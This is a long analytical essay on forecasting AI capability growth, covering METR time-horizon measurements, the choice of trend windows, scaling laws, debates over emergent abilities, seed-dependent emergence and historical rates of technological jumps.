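By November, METR had changed the test. Cotra made the January forecast while METR was still using its original suite, but METR measured Opus 4.6 on a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. Measurements on that suite became unreliable above 16 hours, and its chart ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview. Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November update used new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reach about a working week, which would be nearer 40 hours.

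If the 27-hour figure is accurate and METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the horizon will reach about 35 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's January median would then be too low by about two months of progress, and the March figure of 100 hours would be too high by more than five months.

But the old and new suites do not seem to share a scale. A five-hour horizon in November 2025 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 50 hours after a year, not 27. Either the new tasks give every model a lower horizon, or progress that year was slower than the fitted pace. If the tasks explain the whole difference, the horizon on the old suite would be about 64 hours at the end of December. The errors would then be reversed, with the January median about five months too low and the March figure only a little over two months too high.

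The March revision probably overcorrected, since 100 hours is too high on both calculations and Cotra expected more than that. The size of the overcorrection depends on a conversion between suites, which these figures don't include. Cotra's implied pace has held up much better than the predicted level, because METR's doubling time of 3.6 months almost exactly matches that of the one-year window.

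### Forecasting halfway between two trends

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, made a similar choice but did not go all the way back to the seven-year line. According to his *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would continue or revert to the mean. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, and progress then stayed on the faster trend.

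If the horizon doubles every 7 months on the slower trend and every 3.5 months on the faster one, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 or 10.8 in a year. A forecaster who averages the two growth rates predicts a factor of about 6. That forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8 if the fast trend continues, and too high by the same factor if the slow one returns. After two years, it is off by a factor of about 3.3 in either case.

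If the two outcomes are equally likely, the halfway figure has the lowest average squared error, measured in doublings. But it describes the forecaster's beliefs poorly, because neither trend leads there. Someone who gives the fast trend a 50% chance should place their 80th percentile on or above that trend.

Todd greatly underestimated progress on some benchmarks. In August 2025, Todd estimated that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. But Todd's forecast of a six-hour horizon at 80% success, twice what most of an expert panel expected, still looked on track in October.

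Todd's error came partly from not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. A straight line through the first two readings, 2% and 4%, gives only 10%. The doubling cannot continue as the score nears 100%, but by then the straight line has missed most of the rise. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

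Both Cotra and Todd wrote their accounts after the fast trend had held. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same halfway forecasts would have looked too high. The two cases also largely concern the same acceleration, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence about window choice.

### Testing for a change of slope

Instead of picking a window by feel, a forecaster can test which curve would have predicted best. METR tried this in its original work on time horizons. According to METR, an exponential trend fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. However, a single exponential still assumes that the doubling time stayed constant throughout.

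Epoch AI allowed for changes of pace in its April 2026 acceleration study, which considered eight candidate trends. The first was one straight line through all the data. Two others used more than one straight line. One of these had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the other had a single break at the best-fitting date. The remaining five were smooth curves that accelerate by different amounts, up to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Epoch AI took the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line on that measure meant steady exponential growth.

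Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early results, checked its predictions against all later results, then added one more result and repeated the process. The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, and September 2024 for an index that combined several mathematics tests. The main score was the error over the following six months. This procedure is close to what a forecaster does, so it is better evidence about windows than how well a curve matches the data used to fit it.

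The researchers also tested how robust their result was. They repeated the analysis with only record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases, and with two kinds of daily series, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. They then dropped single results or blocks of a tenth of the data to see whether a different curve would fit best. The broad finding that progress had accelerated on most measures did not change.

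Reasoning models began with a jump and then followed a steeper trend, so the best window depends on the kind of model as well as the date. A short window that spans their arrival would include the one-off jump in the slope and overstate the new pace. A window with only reasoning models avoids this, but at first it has very few points. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have fitted the steeper trend, because OpenAI released the first reasoning model later that year.

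Forecasters now face the same choice with newer data. OpenAI has published the average prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to these results. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If the new slope lasts, one more year will reduce the error as much as seven years at the old one. But the new slope rests on less than ten months of models from one company, and they also fitted the date of the break to the data, which makes some change of slope easier to find.

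### Uncertainty in the time horizon itself

Forecasters who choose a window for time horizons are fitting a trend to estimates, each of which comes from another fitted curve. METR's original method assumes, for each model, that

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is how long a task takes a skilled person. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero at 50%. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(α/β). A smaller β means the chance of success declines more slowly as tasks get longer, which moves the 50% and 80% horizons further apart.

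Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and few remain that the best models fail. Most tasks in METR's original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The larger suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, including four that it solved every time. METR had timed people on only five of the 19 and estimated how long the others would take.

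The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 follows from this. It spans about 3.6 doublings, or roughly one year of progress at the fast pace and two years at the old one. Cotra considers this widening a strength of the measure. On an ordinary benchmark, the interval around a score narrows as the model approaches 100%, even though we then learn less from the test about what the model can do.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12 hours on 3 March after finding a mistake in its modelling. The correction was about a quarter of a doubling, the same size as the allowance Cotra had made in January for the faster trend.

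Reasonable changes to the method can matter more. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the mix of tasks alone often leaves time horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR's curve is very sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks, which tends to make its slope too shallow. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

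The difficulty of METR's tasks also does not rise steadily with their length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log₂(t). They found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

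They also found that repeated attempts add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Models succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

None of this overturns the exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it to hours, the results nearly matched METR's published horizons after rescaling, so METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where its hours are misleading. The conversion matters more for forecasts, because tasks longer than those in the suite could be unusually close together or far apart in difficulty. A forecaster could therefore predict the growth in ability correctly and still get the number of hours badly wrong.

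*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times humans take to complete METR's tasks. METR treats each time as exact, although some come from very few attempts and others are estimates. Accounting for that uncertainty widened the intervals for the models' time horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

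The doubling time is stable because an error that affects all tasks alike moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If every human time were half what it should be, every horizon would be halved too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for its harder tasks. If METR did, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart implies.

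These measurement problems affect an extrapolation less than the choice of window does. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year's growth is a factor of ten, and changing the doubling time by 10% moves that factor to between eight and 13. Switching from the seven-year window to the one-year window raises a year's growth from a factor of about three to about 11. Uncertainty about the level matters more for predicting when a threshold stated in hours will be crossed, because at the current pace a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by more than four months.

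### Abilities with no trend to extend

Choosing a different past period doesn't help forecast an ability that barely exists yet, because if every past model scored close to zero on a test, all the trend lines are flat. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues on these grounds that forecasters who rely on extrapolation will dramatically underestimate AI. Erdil accepts that trends often give the more reliable estimate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but expects most of the future economic gains to come from tasks it cannot yet do at all.

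The essay's main evidence is a series of past descriptions of AI that went out of date. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that automation depended on whether a programmer could specify the right action in every contingency. Deep learning soon removed that limit. Economists later described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, shortly before systems that generate text and images came to dominate the field. In 2016, Andrew Ng published a table of important AI abilities that included none of the ones that seemed most important in 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions.

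Erdil sees the same error in economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The forecast multiplies three estimates: language models could affect 20% of tasks, automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those, and it would cut their costs by about 15%. Erdil considers the calculation reasonable for a somewhat better version of existing language models, but it holds the list of affected tasks fixed for a decade.

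Erdil starts from the human brain instead of a trend. The brain shows that a certain amount of computing power and data is enough to learn any task people can do. Erdil estimates that AI developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, its data, so what they lack is a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ computing operations. Developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ on AI, and Erdil expected that total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to be at any power of ten between what developers had already used and 10⁴⁵, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is about 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

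The answer depends mostly on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for it. The calculation also doesn't predict when any particular ability will appear, so a developer could not use it to decide when to strengthen safeguards. It is useful because it gives a substantial probability to abilities that a trend line would almost rule out. The objection to trend lines is weakest for software tasks, where models have a long record, and strongest for dangerous capabilities on which every tested model still scores near zero.

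### Mistaking a fast year for a new trend

Forecasters who have just missed an acceleration may be too quick to see the next one. Suppose the index keeps rising at one point a month, with the same monthly scatter of two points. The average monthly gain over a six-month period will still be two points or more about 11% of the time. A forecaster who checks twice a year and adopts the new slope whenever the pace seems to have doubled will therefore be wrong about once every four and a half years. A one-off jump is even more misleading. A seven-point jump adds more than a point a month to the pace estimated from a six-month window, but only about a tenth of a point to one estimated from five years.

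Expectations for 2025 are a counterexample to the cases of Cotra and Todd. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would make progress very fast that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

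The same post shows how much an estimate from a short window can change. In August, the estimated doubling time for 2025 was about 135 days, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. When Cotra later looked back on the whole of 2025, the estimate for that year was about three and a half months, or 107 days. Over twelve months, a doubling time of 135 days gives growth by a factor of 6.5, while 107 days gives a factor of nearly 11. Later models account for some of the change, and METR's revision of its task suite may account for some too.

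A trend can also hold on tests but be a poor guide to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with OpenAI and Google data on how well models handled real tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that the ECI may not be the ideal measure and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. METR's new tasks suggest the same, though less starkly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

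Choosing a longer window would not close this gap, because the gap comes from which tasks the trend covers. Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far less between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. That comparison covers only four months, so it is as noisy as any other short window.

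## Why scaling laws can miss abrupt gains in task success

Forecasters can avoid choosing between past trends by predicting from a model's inputs instead of its release date. Before training starts, developers decide how much computing power to use, and forecasters can use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from that amount. The prediction is usually close. Predicting whether the model will be able to do a particular task is much harder, because task success can rise abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

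### From computing power to loss

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form of the law as

loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), d is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the constants to past training runs. The constant ε is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Training compute, the total number of calculations, is proportional to p × d. If a developer splits a compute budget c optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above ε is proportional to c^(−ικ/(ι + κ)). If ι and κ are both 0.3, for example, ten times the compute cuts that part by 29%, and another tenfold increase cuts what remains of it by another 29%.

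Even predicting loss from scale requires care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only four or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not recover the law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that small errors compound in extrapolations of the loss to much larger models.

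### From loss to task success

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.105, and 99% gives 0.010. The scaling law predicts the average loss over a huge body of text. If only one token in 10,000 matters for a task, an improvement from 90% to 99% on those tokens lowers the average loss by about 0.00001, which is too little to notice.

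Many tasks also require a long run of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability r, and one mistake ruins the attempt, it completes n steps with probability rⁿ. The table gives results for six invented models on a thirty-step task. Each model makes roughly half as many mistakes per step as the one before. The last column gives the values on a straight line through the first two results.

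| Model | Reliability per step | Success on thirty steps | Forecast from the first two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0000001% | (fitted) |
| 2 | 80% | 0.12% | (fitted) |
| 3 | 90% | 4% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 95% | 21% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 98% | 55% | 0.50% |
| 6 | 99% | 74% | 0.62% |

The forecaster expects almost no progress and is wrong by more than 70 percentage points at the end. Refitting the line after the third model raises the forecast for the sixth to only about 10%. A more sophisticated curve would not help much either, because the early results contain so little information. On a test of 100 such tasks, the second model would have an 88% chance of solving none, so its score would usually match the first model's.

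These models show no jump in failure rate per step. The length of task they can complete also follows a steady trend. A model with 98% reliability per step completes a task of about 34 steps half the time, and one with 99% completes a task of about 69 steps half the time, so halving the failure rate doubles the length. This is one reason time horizons can grow smoothly while success on any single long task rises abruptly.

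In real tasks, models can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, and some steps are much harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that models usually succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, which suggests that failures often come from particular obstacles rather than from an equal risk at every step.

Multiple-choice tests don't involve a long chain of steps, but scores on them can still change abruptly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, attribute this to the wrong answers, because a model scores a point only if it gives the correct option more probability than each of a few specific alternatives. Suppose it gives the correct option 30% and a wrong one 32%. Shifting two percentage points from the wrong option to the correct one turns a failure into a success. If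 both probabilities rise but the wrong option's rises faster, the model can go from right to wrong even though it gives the correct option more probability than before. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, which a scaling law for average loss does not provide.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They accepted that loss follows smooth curves over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute. But on dozens of tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

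Such a plateau misled experts on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so more scale had been enough.

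In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so the score can stay at zero while the model improves steadily. If researchers score the same outputs with a continuous metric, such as the probability of the correct answer, many of the jumps disappear. The thirty-step table is an example.

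Wei and colleagues had already considered that explanation. They checked six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model picks a single label and there are no steps to compound. They also could not use the improving loss to predict the model size at which a jump would come.

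Other researchers objected that some smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities a model assigns to the options. Suppose two models ignore the question. One always puts all its probability on the first of four options and gets an average score of 1.5. The other gives each option 25% and gets 0.75. Lower is better, so moving from the first model to the second looks like great progress, even though neither has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

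The dispute has since narrowed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checks before claiming emergence, including using a continuous score, reporting results for easy and hard questions separately, and varying the prompts.

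### When only full success is dangerous

Whether a jump is an artefact of the metric matters less for safety, because harm can depend on the same all-or-nothing metric. Suppose an attacker needs thirty correct steps to break into a network. If reliability per step rises from 95% in one model to 98% in the next, the chance of a break-in rises from 21% to 55%, even if reliability improved smoothly. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about policy, where the metric people care about most may be discontinuous by nature.

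Forecasters can still use a smooth metric to anticipate a jump if they know how to convert it into a probability of full success, but small errors in the inputs can change the result greatly. A forecaster who predicts 95% reliability per step on a 30-step task expects 21% success. If the true failure rate is double or half the predicted rate, success will be 4% or 47%, respectively. Halving the number of steps has about the same effect as halving the failure rate. If the model finds a 15-step route, 95% reliability gives 46% success.

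A model becomes dangerous at a lower reliability when attackers can make repeated attempts. At 90% per-step reliability, a single attempt succeeds 4% of the time, but at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds 58% of the time. A developer who tests for success on a single attempt would therefore detect the danger too late if attackers can easily retry.

### Random emergence across seeds

The examples so far assume that all models of the same size have the same ability. Each training run starts from random numbers determined by a value called the seed. In scaling studies, researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they cannot tell how much the result depends on the seed.

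In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. This experiment used 200 seeds at each model size, and a similar counting task used 250. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others mostly failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures.

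Training one model at each size gives one result from each distribution. The curve jumps if the results for two neighbouring sizes happen to fall in different clusters, and looks smooth if they fall in the same one. Zhao and colleagues found seeds that produced each pattern with identical data and settings.

The two clusters remained when the researchers rescored the answers by the largest loss on any single token, a continuous measure, so they were not an artefact of strict scoring. No model with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers. Above that minimum, successful runs appeared abruptly, but at first they were a minority.

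The researchers then studied real language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset parts of the final layers at random and continued the training on mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mix.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training mix | Result across 80 runs |
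|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most runs score near zero |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | Some runs score near zero, others 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | All runs score around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All runs score around 25% or more |

Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%, so the models near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. The jump was mainly in the ability to give a valid answer, and much less in knowledge. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU questions. The ordinary training loss, however, had a single smooth peak across runs, so it would not have shown which runs had learned the format.

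Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect during training. They used the Pythia family of open models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and 154 saved checkpoints per run. In the main task, a model saw a string, then most of the same string again, and had to supply the last item.

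Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. The timing varied by seed, and larger models learned earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Because that probability is a continuous metric, strict scoring cannot explain the jump.

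Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause. A language model's attention heads determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the ability appeared, several heads had just learned to attend to specific positions, such as the previous token or the matching place in the first copy. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had lacked little except those patterns.

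Both studies used small models and elementary tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues say that whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way is an open question. If they do, an accurate forecast of the average score across many runs can be far from the score of every individual run. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and half of all runs succeed. The average is 45%, but no model scores near that. If only a tenth succeed, the average is 9%, the median is zero, and the 95th percentile is 90%. A developer that trains one very large model needs to know the chance of success and how capable a successful model would be.

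Small models could provide an early warning, because a few of them may succeed long before most do. But finding those few takes many training runs. If one run in ten succeeds, ten runs with different random seeds will all fail about 35% of the time, and a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Loss can follow a smooth scaling law even when individual abilities make random jumps. Baherwani and colleagues favour an earlier hypothesis, the quantization model of scaling, in which a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly. The average loss falls smoothly because it combines many small drops that happen at different times.

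### How often task-level scaling laws work

Averaging over tasks has a similar effect. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a scaling law that links loss to average performance over many tasks, and left the prediction of individual tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to its 46 tasks and examined each one separately. They looked for a close fit to a simple curve,

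score = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the model's perplexity, another way of expressing its loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 fell into five groups. On some, larger models did worse, or improved and then declined. Others had very noisy results or no trend. The last group showed breakthroughs, with little progress followed by a rapid rise. So the 39% does not mean that models jump on the remaining 61% of tasks, only that the simple curve is a poor guide to them.

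The outcome also depended on experimental details. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study that used some of the same training data, and three of them showed different trends. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second, which used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because the models there covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data looked better.

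Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on existing results from two projects, which may share biases, and they say better techniques may overcome these difficulties. Capabilities seem to follow loss more closely when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data reach the same capabilities at the same perplexity, even if they differ in size or design. But they add that those capabilities can be hard to predict, which also matters for proposals to limit AI by perplexity.

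### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a jump in task success using models that still scored no better than chance. They fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, so the ability appeared in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples raised the loss at which success began even further.

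They described performance at a given loss L as

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

This line is flat until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises. They modelled E as k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of training examples. After fitting this equation to several values of D, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which ordinary models begin to succeed.

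The researchers fitted the curves to models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, they could predict emergence from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The lead was 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, although a prediction at a shorter lead narrowly failed. It was 2.3 times on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, a fourfold lead would give a year's notice and a twofold lead would give six months.

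This fine-tuning method is the only newer one that directly addresses abilities no existing model shows, but the forecaster must already know which ability to look for and have examples of it. Snell and colleagues also doubt that it will work as well for agents, which combine many skills. They applied it to APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) solved almost nothing. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no suitable larger model existed to check this. Forecasters can extrapolate much further once an ability is visible, and OpenAI has predicted scores in such cases from models with a thousandth of the compute.

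Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score the best models can reach with a given amount of compute. They collected results from thousands of open models and estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pre-training compute, the compute spent before any fine-tuning. An S-shaped curve described this boundary well. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked what share of models from the next period scored below it. On four of six benchmarks, that share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

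This method is useful because it concerns the upper tail, which a fit to the average ignores. But an error of two percentage points is large when only 2% of models are meant to exceed the boundary, because the actual share could be 4%. The researchers also limited the main test to levels of compute that both periods covered. The result therefore shows that the boundary was fairly stable within that range, but it is much weaker evidence about models trained with more compute than any before.

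A third approach is to have a neural network learn the shapes of scaling curves. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such a network, NeuNeu, on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu predicts task scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in its first 20% and the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. Averaging the loss across tokens would discard some of the information in those probabilities.

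Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the fitted curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss. On unfamiliar model families, which differed in size and training data and in one case in basic design, the fitted curves' errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones. NeuNeu was still the most accurate method on these families.

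NeuNeu can help a developer decide early whether a training run is going well, but it cannot forecast a model's performance before training starts. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results, which is good calibration for ordinary outcomes. However, that figure and the small average error are only weak evidence of how well it predicts rare jumps.

### Gains from new training methods

A scaling law fitted only to compute describes how performance varied with compute under the training methods of the time. If a new method makes better use of the same compute, the law's prediction stays the same, and collecting more data from older models will not correct it. In the thirty-step example, suppose a new method teaches a model with 90% reliability on each step to catch and repair half of its mistakes. Success rises from 4% to 21%, but the forecast does not change because the compute used for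 the original training is the same.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise their boundary at fixed compute. Forecasters would find out only after the jump, when too many new models exceeded the boundary. Something similar happened in mathematics, where the boundary kept rising from one period to the next. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures hold parameter count fixed but not compute, so some of the gain may come from training on more data.

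A method can also fail in small models but help in large ones. Wei and colleagues report that prompting models to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only at about 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped those with around 68 billion. Another team soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. A forecaster who had tried either technique only on small models of the original design would have concluded that it did not work.

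Baherwani and colleagues created an extreme case with a small model and a puzzle in which each output depended on eight of 16 input cells. The model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but when the researchers nudged its attention towards the right cells, it learned the puzzle in under 1,000. They knew the right cells in advance, which nobody does for ordinary language. Still, the experiment shows that a curve can be flat because of an obstacle that a change of method removes.

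A trend over time accounts for new methods somewhat better than a law based on compute, because its slope already reflects the usual pace of improvement in methods. It still misses unusually large improvements. Reasoning models, which brought both a jump and a steeper trend, are the clearest recent example. Suppose better methods and more compute together halve the failure rate per step every year, and then one new method cuts it from 10% to 1%. That is more than three years of progress at the trend's pace. Success on the thirty-step task would rise from 4% to 74%, and a law fitted on compute alone would have predicted no change.

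## How large and how frequent capability jumps have been

When neither a trend nor a scaling law predicts a jump, a forecaster can still look at how often jumps have happened and how big they were. Other technologies have a long record, but researchers have mostly searched it for jumps far larger than any they have measured in AI. AI's record is short and depends heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

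### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts collected cases of sudden technological progress in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly. The group expanded the collection until 2020, when it covered 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and chess program ratings.

The researchers measured each jump in years of trend progress, then subtracted the years that had passed since the previous data point. In their example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a century without progress followed by a sudden return to the trend does not count as a jump.

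AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

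Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps. On average, about 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were such jumps. Nuclear weapons produced a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. But 18 of the trends had no jump of even ten years, including the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, an image-recognition program that became famous in 2012, did not produce a jump of that size either, although the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

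The number of jumps also depends on the shape of the assumed trend. The researchers counted a total of 17 jumps in the tonnage and displacement of Royal Navy ships when they assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when they assumed hyperbolic growth.

In a separate description of its methods, AI Impacts (2019) explains that it gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, from sources including questions posted online, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. Choosing trends this way makes jumps look much more common than they are. Suppose that only 50 trends in every 1,000 contain a large robust jump, and that people suggest half of those 50 but only one in twenty of the rest. The list of suggestions will then have about 72 trends, a third of which contain a jump. AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 32% of its trends, but the true share could still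 be 5%. The group treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

AI Impacts also found large jumps in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product served its main purpose. An index that combines many benchmarks is closer to a measure of overall performance, so it may jump less often than a score for one narrow skill, though six trends are not much evidence.

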